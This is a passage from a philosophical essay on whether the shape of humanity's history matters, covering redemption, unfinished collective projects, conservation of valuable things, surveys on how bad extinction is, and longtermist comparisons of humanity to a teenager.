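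But redemption might add some value to the whole without compensating the victims. Parents who lose a child in an accident sometimes campaign for a safety law, and they may think it matters a great deal that something good came of the death. They don't think the law makes the death any less bad for the child.

Suppose the three periods of a history would have scored 5, 5 and 8, but a famine reduces the first score to 2. Later generations learn from the famine to store grain, and their scores already include the benefits. If learning from the famine fully made up for it, the history would be worth 18, as though nobody had starved. On the weaker view, the famine still takes away 3, and learning from it adds something smaller, perhaps 1, for a total of 16. The people who starved still have 2. It seems about right that this history is slightly better than 8, 5, 2, which is worth 15 if nothing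 comparable happens in it, but worse than 9, 6, 3, which is worth 18 and in which everyone is better off than in 8, 5, 2.

The weaker view also gives a god no reason to arrange a famine to teach a lesson, as long as the lesson always adds less value than the famine takes away. The reason for this limit is that redeeming something makes it less bad than it would otherwise have been, but does not make it good that it happened.

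It is harder to say why the lesson should add anything beyond its benefits. In 1854 the physician John Snow traced an outbreak of cholera in London to a public water pump, and the deaths helped to show that people caught the disease from dirty water. Snow might instead have discovered this in a laboratory in the same year, with just as many people dying and just as many later being saved. Some people will feel that history would then have been worse, because nobody would have learned anything from the deaths, but this feeling seems much weaker than in Velleman's case of the encyclopedia. A defender of the sum view can reasonably say that the lesson matters only because it saves lives.

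The case for redemption is stronger when people gave something up for a goal and others later reached it. In *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, Portmore (2007) argues that redeeming a person's own sacrifices is in itself good for her. He imagines Abe and Bert, who want the same thing equally badly. Abe thinks he can get it by pressing a button once, and Bert thinks he has to press one for an hour every day for a year. Bert seems to gain more if he succeeds. Portmore explains this by arguing that Bert has sacrificed more and that success keeps his sacrifice from being wasted. The success must come partly from the person's own efforts, because a windfall doesn't count as an achievement.

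Susan B. Anthony campaigned for American women's right to vote for about half a century and died in 1906, fourteen years before the Nineteenth Amendment granted it. Philosophers disagree about whether events after a person's death can affect how well her life went. If they can, and Portmore is right about sacrifice, the people who won the amendment made Anthony's life go better by finishing what she had worked for. They couldn't do the same for a woman who also died in 1906 without the vote but had never campaigned for it.

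## Humanity's unfinished projects

Susan B. Anthony needed successors to finish her campaign for women's suffrage. If humanity had died out in 1910, no one would have finished it, and everything else people were working on would have been left incomplete too. Some philosophers think that leaving such work unfinished is part of what would make human extinction bad, along with the deaths and the loss of future happiness.

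Jonathan Bennett needed an explanation of this sort because he rejected the common view that extinction would be bad because it would prevent many happy lives. In *On maximizing happiness*, Bennett (1978) counts only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist. If someone creates a miserable person, an actual person suffers, but a happy person who never exists loses nothing. Yet Bennett wanted humanity to go on. In a passage Knutzen quotes, he says "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", since it has been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours aren't complete.

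Bennett suggested that there might be a duty to finish important business, but he eventually decided that his attitude was a personal preference rather than a matter of principle. He therefore has no argument to offer a person who finds the story dull and doesn't mind if it stops. Knutzen tries to turn Bennett's preference into a reason that such a person should accept too.

### Projects with a goal

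Knutzen's explanation depends on telic projects, which have a goal that people can reach or approach. His main example is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. Nature may not be fully comprehensible, or human minds may be too weak, but people can still get closer to understanding it. He thinks art has no such goal. Picasso reportedly said after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." It makes sense to ask whether people should go on painting, but not whether they should complete painting.

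Knutzen uses "perpetuation-value" to mean the value of keeping a good thing going. It has no natural limit, because there can always be more happiness or more art. Progress-value is the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal, and it runs out once people reach it. He claims that extinction would deprive us of progress-value as well as perpetuation-value.

An unfinished project gives humanity a reason to survive only if its goal is worth reaching. A climber near the summit has a reason to continue only if getting there would be a real accomplishment or a good experience. If humanity had counted nine-tenths of the grains of sand in the Sahara, finishing the count would not be a reason to survive.

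Knutzen also sets aside moral goals. Feeding everybody may be more important than launching another space probe, but nobody would be hungry if humanity were extinct. Hunger is therefore a reason to feed whoever exists, but not to make sure that people exist. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could be a reason for humanity to continue. The argument seems right about hunger, but it is less clear that it applies to justice. Derek Parfit describes a view on which extinction would be terrible partly because it would stop the advance towards a just world community. Extinction would end injustice without giving anyone the just society that people had been trying to build.

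### A relay race over many lifetimes

In a relay race only the last runner crosses the finish line, but the whole team wins. Knutzen imagines a relay that takes several lifetimes. The early runners are dead by the time their team wins, but they still share in the victory. In the same way, an astronomer who spends her life recording the positions of stars can share in a discovery that someone else makes from her records two centuries later.

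This offers the builders in Kant's history something better than toil for other people's benefit, since the finished building would be partly their achievement. But it is hard to say who belongs to the team. Knutzen notes that science depends on institutions and on a wide division of labour. A farmer whose taxes paid for an observatory contributed, but she might not have thought of herself as part of the team.

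Knutzen thinks it would be narcissistic to care about humanity's future achievements mainly because of our own tiny contribution to them, so he doesn't want his view to depend on anyone's contribution. A person who has contributed nothing to physics can still hope that people will finish it.

Knutzen also denies that the team is an extra being with interests of its own. A runner can want her team to win without believing in anything beyond its members, so the theory doesn't need Hegel's Spirit. A reviewer asked him whose business is unfinished, given that science long belonged to privileged classes in a few cultures and sometimes set back other people's projects as it advanced. Knutzen answers that "humanity's business" is shorthand for all human business of the right kind, and that a project doesn't have to be everybody's for its loss to matter. This is a fair answer about extinction, which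 stops every project at once, but it doesn't help when one group's project crowds out another's. He treats that as a separate question of justice.

### Progress that makes nobody better off

A defender of the sum view could also say that people should finish science, because medicine would improve and people would enjoy knowing more. Knutzen finds this explanation attractive but incomplete. He thinks that if physicists discovered a single theory of all the forces and nobody was better off as a result, the discovery would still be meaningful.

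A future could be full of meaningful lives without being meaningful as a whole. Suppose that a million years from now, culture has developed as far as it can. People still have friends, make art and think about quantum physics. Their lives may be as meaningful as ours, but their history no longer progresses.

Knutzen gives two cases in which the more meaningful future contains less welfare. In one, humanity can either last a long time with little cultural development or last a shorter time and fulfil its whole cultural potential. In the other, humanity can have either a short future with a huge population and little progress in its projects, or a long future with a small population and much more progress. Average well-being is the same in each future, but the future with less progress has more people and therefore more total welfare. For example, if average well-being is 5, the future with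 less progress might have 400 billion people and a total welfare of 2,000 billion, while the other has 300 billion people and a total of 1,500 billion.

If the sum view counts only welfare, it favours the future with the larger total in both cases. Knutzen thinks a person could reasonably choose the future with more progress. He isn't simply valuing a long history, because the future with more progress is the shorter one in the first case and the longer one in the second.

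Choosing progress here is easier to accept than preferring the improving history to Decline+, because the only drawback is that 100 billion people never exist, and Bennett would say that this does not harm them. The choice would be much harder if finishing physics also lowered everyone's well-being from 5 to 4. Knutzen does not say how much welfare a gain in meaning is worth. He says only that meaning would still have some weight even if welfare almost always outweighed it.

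He also raises a worry about his own view. Suppose people all over the world could pass a light from one to the next, making a pattern that would look beautiful from space. Nobody would ever see it, and taking part would do the participants no good, so the exercise seems pointless. If scientific progress needn't make anyone better off, it may be just as pointless, only spread over time instead of space.

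Knutzen replies that anyone who calls progress pointless unless it improves welfare is assuming what he denies. That is true but not enough, because he also thinks the lights are pointless and has to explain the difference. He says that scientists are trying to find something worth knowing, that they achieve it together, and that people can find meaning in taking part and care about the outcome, none of which is true of the lights. He suggests that a collective process might be meaningful only if enough of the people in it find it so, although no particular person has to. This makes the analogy with the lights much weaker, but it also means that progress might be worth little if the people making it had all stopped caring about it.

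### A good time to stop

Knutzen accepts that progress-value would no longer give humanity a reason to continue if people ever finished their worthwhile projects. He also admits that it would be very implausible to say that extinction would then be no loss at all. He offers unfinished business as one reason among several. People who had completed science would still have their happiness, friendships and art to lose.

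It does follow that humanity could end at a better or a worse time. Handfield points out in *A good exit* that our species will die out whatever we do, because the stars will eventually burn out. We can only delay extinction, so it makes sense to ask what a good ending would be.

Handfield doubts that a species can die too young. He quotes James Lenman, who observes that today will seem to have been humanity's childhood if we survive for countless millennia, and its old age if we disappear tomorrow. Lenman thinks an early end could be tragic for humanity, as it is for a person, only if history had a goal we might fail to reach. Handfield also compares a population the size of New York City's that soon dies out with one the size of Swindon's that lasts far longer. Each life in one has an equally good counterpart in the other, and he sees no reason to prefer either history.

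Knutzen can agree with nearly all of this. He thinks humanity ends too soon if it ends in the middle of something worth finishing. His view doesn't require humanity to have a natural lifespan or history as a whole to have a goal, because people took on the projects themselves.

The strongest reasons to postpone extinction, in Handfield's view, belong to the people who live near the end. He divides each generation's well-being into private goods, which it produces and enjoys itself, and shared goods, which it gets when later generations carry on its projects:

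> well-being of generation *i* = *pᵢ* + *sᵢ(n)*

Suppose a generation's well-being is the sum of its private goods and its shared goods. Its private goods are 5, and its shared goods are 1 if it is the last generation and 3 if one more follows. Having children would therefore raise its well-being from 6 to 8. But suppose the Earth has become almost uninhabitable, so that the children would have private goods of −10 and shared goods of 1, giving them a well-being of −9. The parents have a strong reason to want successors, but it would be better overall if they had none.

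Handfield thinks our descendants are almost certain to face this conflict if they survive long enough. The Sun will swell in about five billion years, and the Earth will be too hot to live on long before that. People could move to other solar systems, but usable energy will eventually run short everywhere.

Lenman suggests that some generation has to see its projects cut short, so it makes no obvious difference, from an impartial point of view, when this happens. That is true of projects that nobody can finish, such as making art or keeping a religion alive. But people could complete a telic project, which has a definite endpoint, centuries before humanity's end, and then the last generation wouldn't have to leave it unfinished.

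Handfield also considers the idea that what matters is the highest level of achievement people ever reach. He doesn't find it very plausible, though he can't refute it. If it is right, survival helps only while people can still surpass their previous best. He quotes Thomas Hurka, who says many of us think Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his late fights against Larry Holmes and Trevor Berbick. By the same reasoning, it would be better for humanity to die out at its peak than to go on and decline.

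The comparison with Ali seems weak. If he had skipped those fights, he would have lost little except the money. But people born after the peak may have lives well worth living even if their physics is second-rate. Handfield himself assumes, for the sake of argument, that it is better for a generation to exist than not if everyone in it is sufficiently well off. So even if a good ending comes after people have finished the important things they started, they needn't die out as soon as the work is done. They would have reason to do so only when life was about to become wretched.

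### If a history is meaningful in the way a life is

Knutzen borrows the idea of meaning from discussions of individual lives, and Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, asks what follows if we take the comparison seriously. He uses Susan Wolf's influential account, on which a person's life gets its meaning from active engagement in projects of worth. The person must care about the project and work on it, not just admire it, and the project must be objectively valuable. Wolf's examples of people with meaningful lives include Mother Teresa, Einstein and Cézanne.

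Of these three, only Einstein was working on the kind of project that Knutzen emphasises. If humanity's history gets its meaning in a similar way, it should also get some from making art and improving people's lives. Finishing the Sagrada Família, the church in Barcelona begun more than 140 years ago, won't complete art. Most countries have outlawed slavery, but people still have to enforce those laws. Masny concludes that our reasons to continue need not end when science does.

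Knutzen could answer that he never denied the value of continuing with art, and only gave it a different name. To that extent, the dispute is about words. But he explains progress-value as a kind of meaning, and Wolf's account of meaning explicitly includes ongoing activities as well as tasks with a goal. So Knutzen needs another reason to treat the meaning in science as special.

On Wolf's account, the reasons could also end in another way. She thinks that once a life is meaningful enough, the person living it may have no self-interested reason to add more meaning to it. Masny allows that a history might also become meaningful enough, but he leaves open when, if ever, that would happen.

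He next imagines a species that has never taken up any valuable project, with no science, no art and no effort to improve anything. It resembles the character Wolf calls the Blob, who lives in "hazy passivity". Its extinction would leave no business unfinished, so Knutzen's reason wouldn't apply. But Wolf thinks a person with a meaningless life has a reason to change it, and parents have a reason to introduce their children to things they might come to care about. If so, the passive species has a reason to start a project, and also a reason to survive if it can reasonably expect to start one.

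This seems to be Masny's best argument, and Knutzen's remark about the climber strengthens it. Knutzen says that being close to finishing something is no reason to go on unless the result would be valuable anyway. If understanding nature is valuable anyway, it was valuable before anyone sought it, and it is unclear why having started should matter so much. Perhaps stopping now would waste the work of everyone who contributed. That answer would fit Velleman's view, but Knutzen doesn't want to rely on such appeals to the past.

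Masny's last argument is about time. Knutzen objects that people who care only about total welfare should prefer one enormous generation to a trillion smaller ones if its total is higher. He says his own view is essentially historical. Masny replies by imagining two futures in which billions of people complete science with the same total effort. It takes fifty years in one and five thousand in the other, only because more people work on it at once in the first. He thinks the two futures are equally meaningful, other things equal. Science takes a long time in practice, but so does producing trillions of happy lives. Someone might prefer science to advance gradually, but a person who cares about welfare could equally prefer happy lives to be spread out over time.

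Masny is right about the length of time, and Knutzen's own trade-off cases support this, since in one of them the shorter future is more meaningful. If anything, fifty years sounds better for the participants, because more of them would live to see the result. But Knutzen can give up the claim about length and keep a claim about order. Even in fifty years, people have to ask the questions before they can answer them, and later discoveries build on earlier ones. Much of an inquiry would no longer make sense if we rearranged its steps, whereas the total happiness in a history doesn't depend on the order of its happy years.

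Masny's conclusion is conditional. If meaning in history resembles meaning in a life, extinction is bad mainly because it would prevent a meaningful future, much as on the welfare view. If Knutzen is right that the reasons end and depend on what people have already begun, he needs a separate account of meaning for histories and can't simply extend Wolf's. The first option explains more of what would make extinction bad, including in the case of the passive species. But it leaves out the distinctive part of Bennett's reaction, that humanity would be stopping in the middle of something.

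### Asking people about extinction

How many people share Bennett's reaction? In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public how bad extinction would be. In their first study, 78% of 183 Americans said it would be bad.

The researchers then adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those participants which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Parfit thought the second was greater, because only extinction leaves no future at all. The researchers describe people who agree with him as finding extinction uniquely bad.

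The study compared 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk, which includes the risk of extinction, as their most important cause. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a basic version of the question or a variation of it. In one variation the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. A fourth, the utopian version, told them that the survivors would recover and that humanity would go on to a very long and happy future without war or crime. The students and the existential-risk group saw only the basic and utopian versions. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

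| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Risk campaigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Among Americans, the sterility version didn't produce significantly different results from the basic version. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims, tend to forget the long term unless someone mentions it, and care about how good the future would be.

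We can't learn much about unfinished projects from any of this. The utopian version comes closest, because it says that after extinction "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". But it also describes a long future in which people are much happier, so we can't tell which part changed participants' minds. Nearly twice as many British participants found zebra extinction uniquely bad as found human extinction uniquely bad, even though zebras have no science to complete, which is a reason not to read Bennett's view into the answers. The low figures in the basic version don't show that people are indifferent to the unfinished story either, since the thought of several billion deaths could easily distract them from it. A better test would describe two equally long and happy futures in which people complete some great project in only one.

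More recently, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked 185 Americans directly how strong they found various reasons why extinction might be good or bad. Among the reasons why it would be bad, participants gave some of their strongest support to the loss of all human progress, along with the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. This is the best evidence that many people feel something like what Bennett felt, but it is ambiguous. Some participants may have been thinking of discoveries that nobody would ever make, and others of the existing languages, laws and libraries that nobody would be left to look after.

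## Keeping what earlier generations made

Languages, laws and libraries last only if people look after them. Masny bases his account of the shape of history on this. He thinks decline is usually worse than improvement because it usually means that people have failed to keep something worth keeping.

His conservationist account has two premises. The first is that we have a distinctive moral reason to keep certain valuable things, even when we could replace them with something better. The second is that failing to keep them is bad in itself, apart from any harm it leads to. The order of good and bad periods isn't part of either premise, but it matters because a thing has to exist before anyone can fail to keep it. A history that starts well and ends badly therefore gives people more chances to fail than one that starts badly and ends well.

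### Why keep something you could replace?

Masny thinks we have a reason to keep the Golden Gate Bridge even if engineers could replace it with a more impressive one, because the bridge is valuable for its own sake. We have no such reason to keep a particular ten-dollar bill when another would do, since a bill is valuable only for what it can buy.

The idea comes mainly from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when a replacement would be more valuable. (Cohen was a socialist, and he didn't mean conservatism in the party-political sense.) *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen says this person treats the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", meaning that the person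 cares about how much beauty there is and not about the statue itself.

The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, expresses it as a condition for replacing one thing, *x*, with another, *y*:

> *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

Here Δ(*x*) is the extra value *x* has because it is the particular thing that already exists. If the old statue is worth 10 and its extra value is 3, a replacement must be worth more than 13. But Bader points out that the new statue will also have extra value once it exists. If that is also 3, a new statue worth 11 has a total value of 14, compared with 13 for the old one, and the bias toward the old statue disappears.

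Masny avoids this problem because he doesn't give the old statue any extra value. He says that we have a reason not to destroy it, and that destroying it is a bad thing to do. The new statue may be good enough to outweigh that reason, but it doesn't cancel the reason just by existing.

Not everything valuable needs to be preserved. Nebel mentions chalk drawings on pavements, which are supposed to fade, and pleasant sensations, which people would swap for better ones. Masny agrees and says we have to ask whether preserving a thing would fit its value and nature, a test that leaves a good deal to judgment.

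Samuel Scheffler, another source of the first premise, attributes the bias to people's attachments. According to Nebel, Scheffler holds that we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with, and nobody is acquainted with a replacement that doesn't exist yet. Nebel objects that we would have reason to save a great work of art or an ecosystem even if nobody appreciated it. He suggests that we should preserve such things for their own sake, because lasting longer is good for them, much as living longer is usually good for a person.

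Masny says that any of these versions could support his account, with slightly different results. The difference matters in Lost Equality, where people may not notice that they are losing their equality. If they had also stopped caring about it, then on Scheffler's version they would have no reason to keep it, and Masny couldn't say that they had failed. So it makes sense that his own version is closer to Cohen's and Johann Frick's. Frick (2017) applies the idea to humanity itself in *On the survival of humanity*, which considers the view that we should keep humanity going because that is the appropriate response to its value, rather than because more happy people would then exist.

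A defender of the sum view might try to explain the bias without accepting the first premise. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that people become attached to the things in their lives and that breaking these attachments hurts. The sum already includes this pain as part of well-being. But the explanation doesn't cover cases where nobody is attached. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that people who judge acts by their results can count historical significance as part of a thing's value. A perfect copy of the Golden Gate Bridge would then be worth less than the original, because nobody drove across the copy in 1937. This handles many of Cohen's cases, but the sum view would have to accept that the value of the present depends partly on the past.

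### From a reason to a worse history

Larry Temkin and Derek Parfit discuss the view that lies, injustice and broken promises make the world worse in one respect even when they have no further bad effects. Masny's second premise extends this view to destroying or neglecting valuable parts of a culture. He argues that his two premises together best explain the cases, rather than defending either on its own. The extension isn't obvious, because neglecting a language, unlike breaking a promise, may wrong nobody.

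If we accept both premises, we can explain the test cases well. Suppose the history 8, 5, 2 declines because people let their schools, courts and music decay, and this neglect takes 2 off its total. It is then worth 13, while 2, 5, 8 is still worth 15. The mayfly generations have nothing to pass on, and nobody can preserve the taste of a vegetable for its own sake, so in those cases the rising and falling histories are equally good. Lost Equality is worse than Found Equality because people neglected something valuable only in Lost Equality. The account also doesn't imply that our lessons cancel our ancestors' suffering, since learning plays no part in it.

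A rising history can even be worse than a falling one. In Masny's example, people in the rising history let a few valuable things be lost, but by luck their lives become far more pleasant. People in the falling history take exceptional care of what they inherit, but by bad luck their lives become far less pleasant. Masny thinks the falling history is better if both contain the same total pleasure. This seems right, because the only thing people in the rising history did differently was to be careless.

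On this account, failing to keep something is bad, but keeping it adds no good beyond the value of the thing itself. Otherwise, Masny says, we would have a reason to make valuable things just to preserve them later, which would be like making a promise just to keep it.

This has the odd consequence that a people who never make anything have a perfect record of conservation, because they have nothing to lose. Masny can answer that a library is good while it stands, whatever happens to it later, but this works only if the penalty for losing it isn't too large. Suppose a library adds 4 to the value of a history. If later neglect subtracts 1, the history is still better for having had the library, but if neglect subtracts 5, it would have been better never to build it. Masny holds that a loss is bad in proportion to the value of what is lost, but doesn't specify the proportion. It presumably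 has to be fairly low, which also limits how often neglect could outweigh everyone's being better off, as it would have to in Decline+.

### Easter Island

Masny's account applies only when a loss depends on what people did or neglected to do. If a volcano buries the only copy of a great poem, nobody has failed to keep it. The obvious objection is that a decline can be tragic even if it was nobody's fault.

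Masny discusses Easter Island, or Rapa Nui. On the version he takes from Jared Diamond's book *Collapse*, a small group of Polynesians settled there around 800, and their civilisation peaked around 1200 and then declined until at least the eighteenth century. Masny thinks the collapse was at least partly due to negligence and lack of foresight, and that his account correctly counts it as bad. Rival tribes competed for status by putting up close to 1,000 stone statues, some weighing 75 tons, and each one took a lot of timber for sledges and levers. Someone might object that a society on an island with so few resources, 1,300 miles from the nearest other land, was always going to fail. Masny replies that the islanders couldn't control how quickly trees grew, but they had some control over how many they used.

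But the collapse probably didn't happen. A population crash leaves survivors and their descendants with less genetic variety, a pattern called a "bottleneck". According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a 2024 study of ancient islanders' genomes found no bottleneck from the 1600s and suggested that a small population grew steadily until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders took away a third of the islanders. J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar, one of the researchers, says in Archaeology's *Genetic Study Offers Clues to History of Easter Island’s Population* (2024) that the result fits a "wealth of hard evidence" from other fields against the collapse theory. In University of Copenhagen's *Easter Island population collapse never happened* (2024), he calls the idea of ecological suicide part of a colonial narrative.

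The forest did disappear, as Popular Archaeology mentions. Genomes show how many people there were, but a steady population can still lose its arts and traditions. So some failure of conservation may have occurred before Europeans arrived in 1722, but Masny can no longer use the island as an example of a society that destroyed itself.

The slave raids might be a better example for Masny. The islanders had a script, rongorongo, which nobody can read today, and the raiders are thought to have carried off many of the people who could. This cultural loss had clear human causes, and although the raiders were outsiders, Masny requires only that the loss be linked to the actions or attitudes of some agent.

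Masny thinks a decline that is nobody's fault is no worse than the matching improvement, as in the mayfly world. This is harder to accept in the case of the buried poem. Cohen thinks we have reason to regret the destruction of a valuable thing as such, and that reason doesn't seem to depend on who or what destroyed it. Masny allows that readers can disagree with him here, holding that bad luck sometimes makes a decline worse too, and still agree that failures of conservation explain many of the other cases.

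### Revolutions and flat histories

Masny thinks losing valuable parts of a culture is bad, but he doesn't regret the Industrial Revolution, which changed nearly everything about how people lived. He argues that much of what disappeared, such as feudalism and mass illiteracy, wasn't worth keeping. Other things were, including the natural environment and the variety of language that standardisation wiped out, but a reason to keep something can be outweighed. About 84% of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, compared with fewer than 10% in the recent figures he cites, and he thinks this gain alone was worth the losses.

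Masny adds that most of us have mixed feelings about such revolutions, and that his account explains why. It does, but so would the simpler view that we lost some good things and gained better ones. The two views have different implications only when the new thing does the same job better than the old one, as when a standard language with more books and more speakers replaces a local dialect. Many people would still regret losing the dialect, which gives Masny's explanation some support.

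A flat history is a more serious problem for the account. Many people would prefer a history that goes 2, 5, 8 to one that stays at 5, 5, 5, but the account appears to give no reason for this preference, since nothing seems to get lost in the flat history. Knutzen similarly complained that a conservative view is compatible with a culture that never changes.

Masny's reply relies on Scheffler, who was writing about immigration and the fear that newcomers would destroy a national culture. Scheffler argued that a culture stays alive because people keep reinterpreting and modifying it, so stopping it from changing would destroy it. "Survival is successful change," he wrote. Unlike the *Mona Lisa*, which is preserved by leaving it alone as far as possible, painting stays alive when people have the chance to try new subjects and techniques. Likewise, keeping up the fight against malaria, which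 kills more than half a million people a year, means looking for new treatments rather than repeating last year's work. Masny concludes that if people look after such practices properly, life will usually improve, and that a long period without improvement is a sign of neglect.

This works well for malaria, because the project has a goal and keeping it going means trying to get closer to it, but it works less well for a language. English has changed enormously in a thousand years, but it would be strange to say that it has improved, or that its speakers would have neglected it if it hadn't. Scheffler shows that a culture has to change to survive, which isn't the same as having to improve. Another problem arises if people fight malaria as hard as they can for centuries and make no progress. Nobody has neglected anything, so Masny has to say that their flat history is no worse than a rising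 one with the same total. Knutzen, who thinks that success in a shared project matters in itself, can say that it is worse.

### Is this a narrative view under another name?

Masny denies that his account is part of Velleman's narrative view, since it does not rely on learning from mistakes or finishing what others began. Failing to keep something does link a later event to an earlier one, so it could be added to Velleman's list of narrative relations. Masny accepts that someone could therefore call his account a version of the narrative view, but he finds the label unhelpful. It would be like calling hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us, a version of the view that several things are good for us, with only one thing on the list.

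He is right that the two views give different verdicts, but both hold that what an event contributes to history can depend on what came before it. On his account, letting a bridge rust is bad because somebody built a bridge worth keeping. The difference is that this judgment doesn't require a plot with a hero, a goal or an ending, and it doesn't depend on whether the bridge's story is a good one.

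Masny's account is also closer to the sum view than it first appears. He gives no weight to the pattern itself, so we could record each act of neglect as a bad event in the period when it happened and then add up the periods. We would need to look at earlier periods only to tell which acts were neglect.

### Using up Compound X

Masny ends with a practical example in which we discover Compound X, an irreplaceable resource that can greatly improve life everywhere but will eventually run out. We can use most of it now, reach a peak quickly and then decline, or we can save most of it and introduce it gradually.

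Suppose there are nine units of it and three periods. Each period is worth 2 without the compound, and each unit adds 1.

| Units used in each period | Resulting history | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 8, 5, 2 | 15 |
| 0, 3, 6 | 2, 5, 8 | 15 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 15 |

On the sum view, it makes no difference whether we use the compound quickly or slowly. Masny thinks we should use it slowly. If we use it quickly, people in the first period will build universities, hospitals and orchestras that their grandchildren can't keep running. Even if the grandchildren do their best, the loss still depends on what people did, because the first generation used up the compound its successors needed.

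The third plan, which Masny doesn't discuss, avoids this loss as well as the second does and also spares the first generation a life at 2. He could say that healthy practices tend to grow and will need more of the compound later, but in this example the history is flat because people shared the compound evenly, not because they neglected anything. So his account gives a clear reason not to peak early, but a much weaker one to save most of the compound for the end.

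Masny compares Compound X to everything we are now using up, including fossil fuels, fresh water, fertile soil and a moderate climate. He thinks we should leave our descendants enough of these to sustain and develop the valuable parts of their culture, which is a higher standard than leaving them enough for lives worth living. People who had plenty to eat but had to close their universities would have enough by the lower standard but not by Masny's.

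## Humanity's story in writing on existential risk

Using up Compound X would leave later generations worse off, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could leave no later generations at all. Writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential, often explain the stakes by treating history as one long life. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who helped start the effective altruism movement at Oxford, both describe humanity as a teenager who may not live to grow up.

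Ord and MacAskill are both longtermists. In an 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, without mentioning a life or a story. But Masny cites Ord's comparison of humanity's history to a life as one reason it is tempting to apply theories about the shape of a life to history. If the case for preventing extinction depended on that comparison, longtermists would need something like collective narrative value. This is the value humanity's history would have because of how its events are connected, in addition to the value of the lives in it.

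### How old is humanity?

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) begins with the fossil record, in which a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. He dates the origin of our species to 200,000 years ago. If a million years were an eighty-year life, humanity would be sixteen, "just old enough to get ourselves in serious trouble".

Humanity's age in this comparison depends heavily on the figures used. MacAskill starts 300,000 years ago, according to a review in Prospect (2022), which would make humanity twenty-four. Ord mentions that *Homo erectus* survived for almost two million years, and a lifespan that long would make us eight. He also says the Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion years, which would make us six days old. This is presumably why he places humanity in its "earliest infancy" in his introduction, although he gives its age as sixteen in the next chapter.

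| Years so far | Years in total | Age on the scale of an eighty-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 million | 16 years |
| 300,000 | 1 million | 24 years |
| 200,000 | 2 million | 8 years |
| 200,000 | 1 billion | 6 days |
| 200,000 | 200,600 | 79 years and 9 months |

The last row uses Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe this century. If the risk stayed at that level and the catastrophe was extinction, humanity would last about six more centuries on average. It would then be like a person of seventy-nine with three months to live. So we can't know how old humanity is in this sense until we know whether it will survive, which is the subject of Ord's book.

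We could also count lives instead of years. In a 2022 newspaper essay, MacAskill asks readers to imagine living every human life in turn. Even if humanity lasts only a million years and its population falls to a tenth of today's, 99.5% of this combined life is still to come, so the reader is "just a few months old". In another essay from that year, excerpted in Hot Air's *What is longtermism and why does it matter?* (2022), he says that humanity is in its adolescence, but also that future people may outnumber past people by thousands or millions to one, which would make humanity less than a month old by this count.

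A species also doesn't age as a person does. Ord puts the risk from natural disasters at no more than about one in 10,000 per century. At a constant risk of that size, a species can expect to last another million years whether it has just appeared or is already 200,000 years old. Nearly all teenagers grow up without anyone planning it, but Ord thinks humanity will stay in danger until people build institutions to reduce the risk. Comparing humanity to a teenager makes the danger seem more likely to pass on its own than Ord believes it is.

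### What the comparison adds

Ord offers several lifespans side by side, so he can't be using the number sixteen as a premise. He uses it partly to motivate people. When an interviewer remarked on his emotional language after a talk in 2019, Ord answered that he had concentrated on framings that make his conclusion seem obvious and natural instead of "maths-y", and that he used only arguments he found compelling himself.

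Ord's comparison of humanity's life to a person's works well for showing readers how short our plans are relative to the time that might be at stake. In a talk published as *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, he says that a four-year election cycle is like four hours in humanity's life, so even visionary people, who think three elections ahead, are planning for half a day. On the scale in his book, the cycle is closer to three hours, but the difference doesn't affect his point.

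Ord also claims that our time, which he calls the Precipice, is pivotal. He says that our response to its dangers "will define our story" and that this is "the meaning of our time". He argues for the claim using probabilities. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of killing everyone each century, our chance of surviving the last 2,000 centuries would have been about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be much smaller. He thinks that nuclear weapons and other technologies raised the total risk to around one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for this one. People will either reduce this risk fairly soon or be destroyed, because at one in six per century, the chance of lasting ten centuries is 16% and the chance of lasting twenty-five is about 1%.

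This follows from the estimates whether or not history resembles a life. If the estimates are much too high, as some readers will think, comparing humanity to a teenager doesn't make them more accurate. Ord's comparison with the Industrial Revolution doesn't depend on that analogy either. He says that if people hadn't begun using fossil fuels when they did, they would probably have done so later, whereas nobody can make up for an extinction later.

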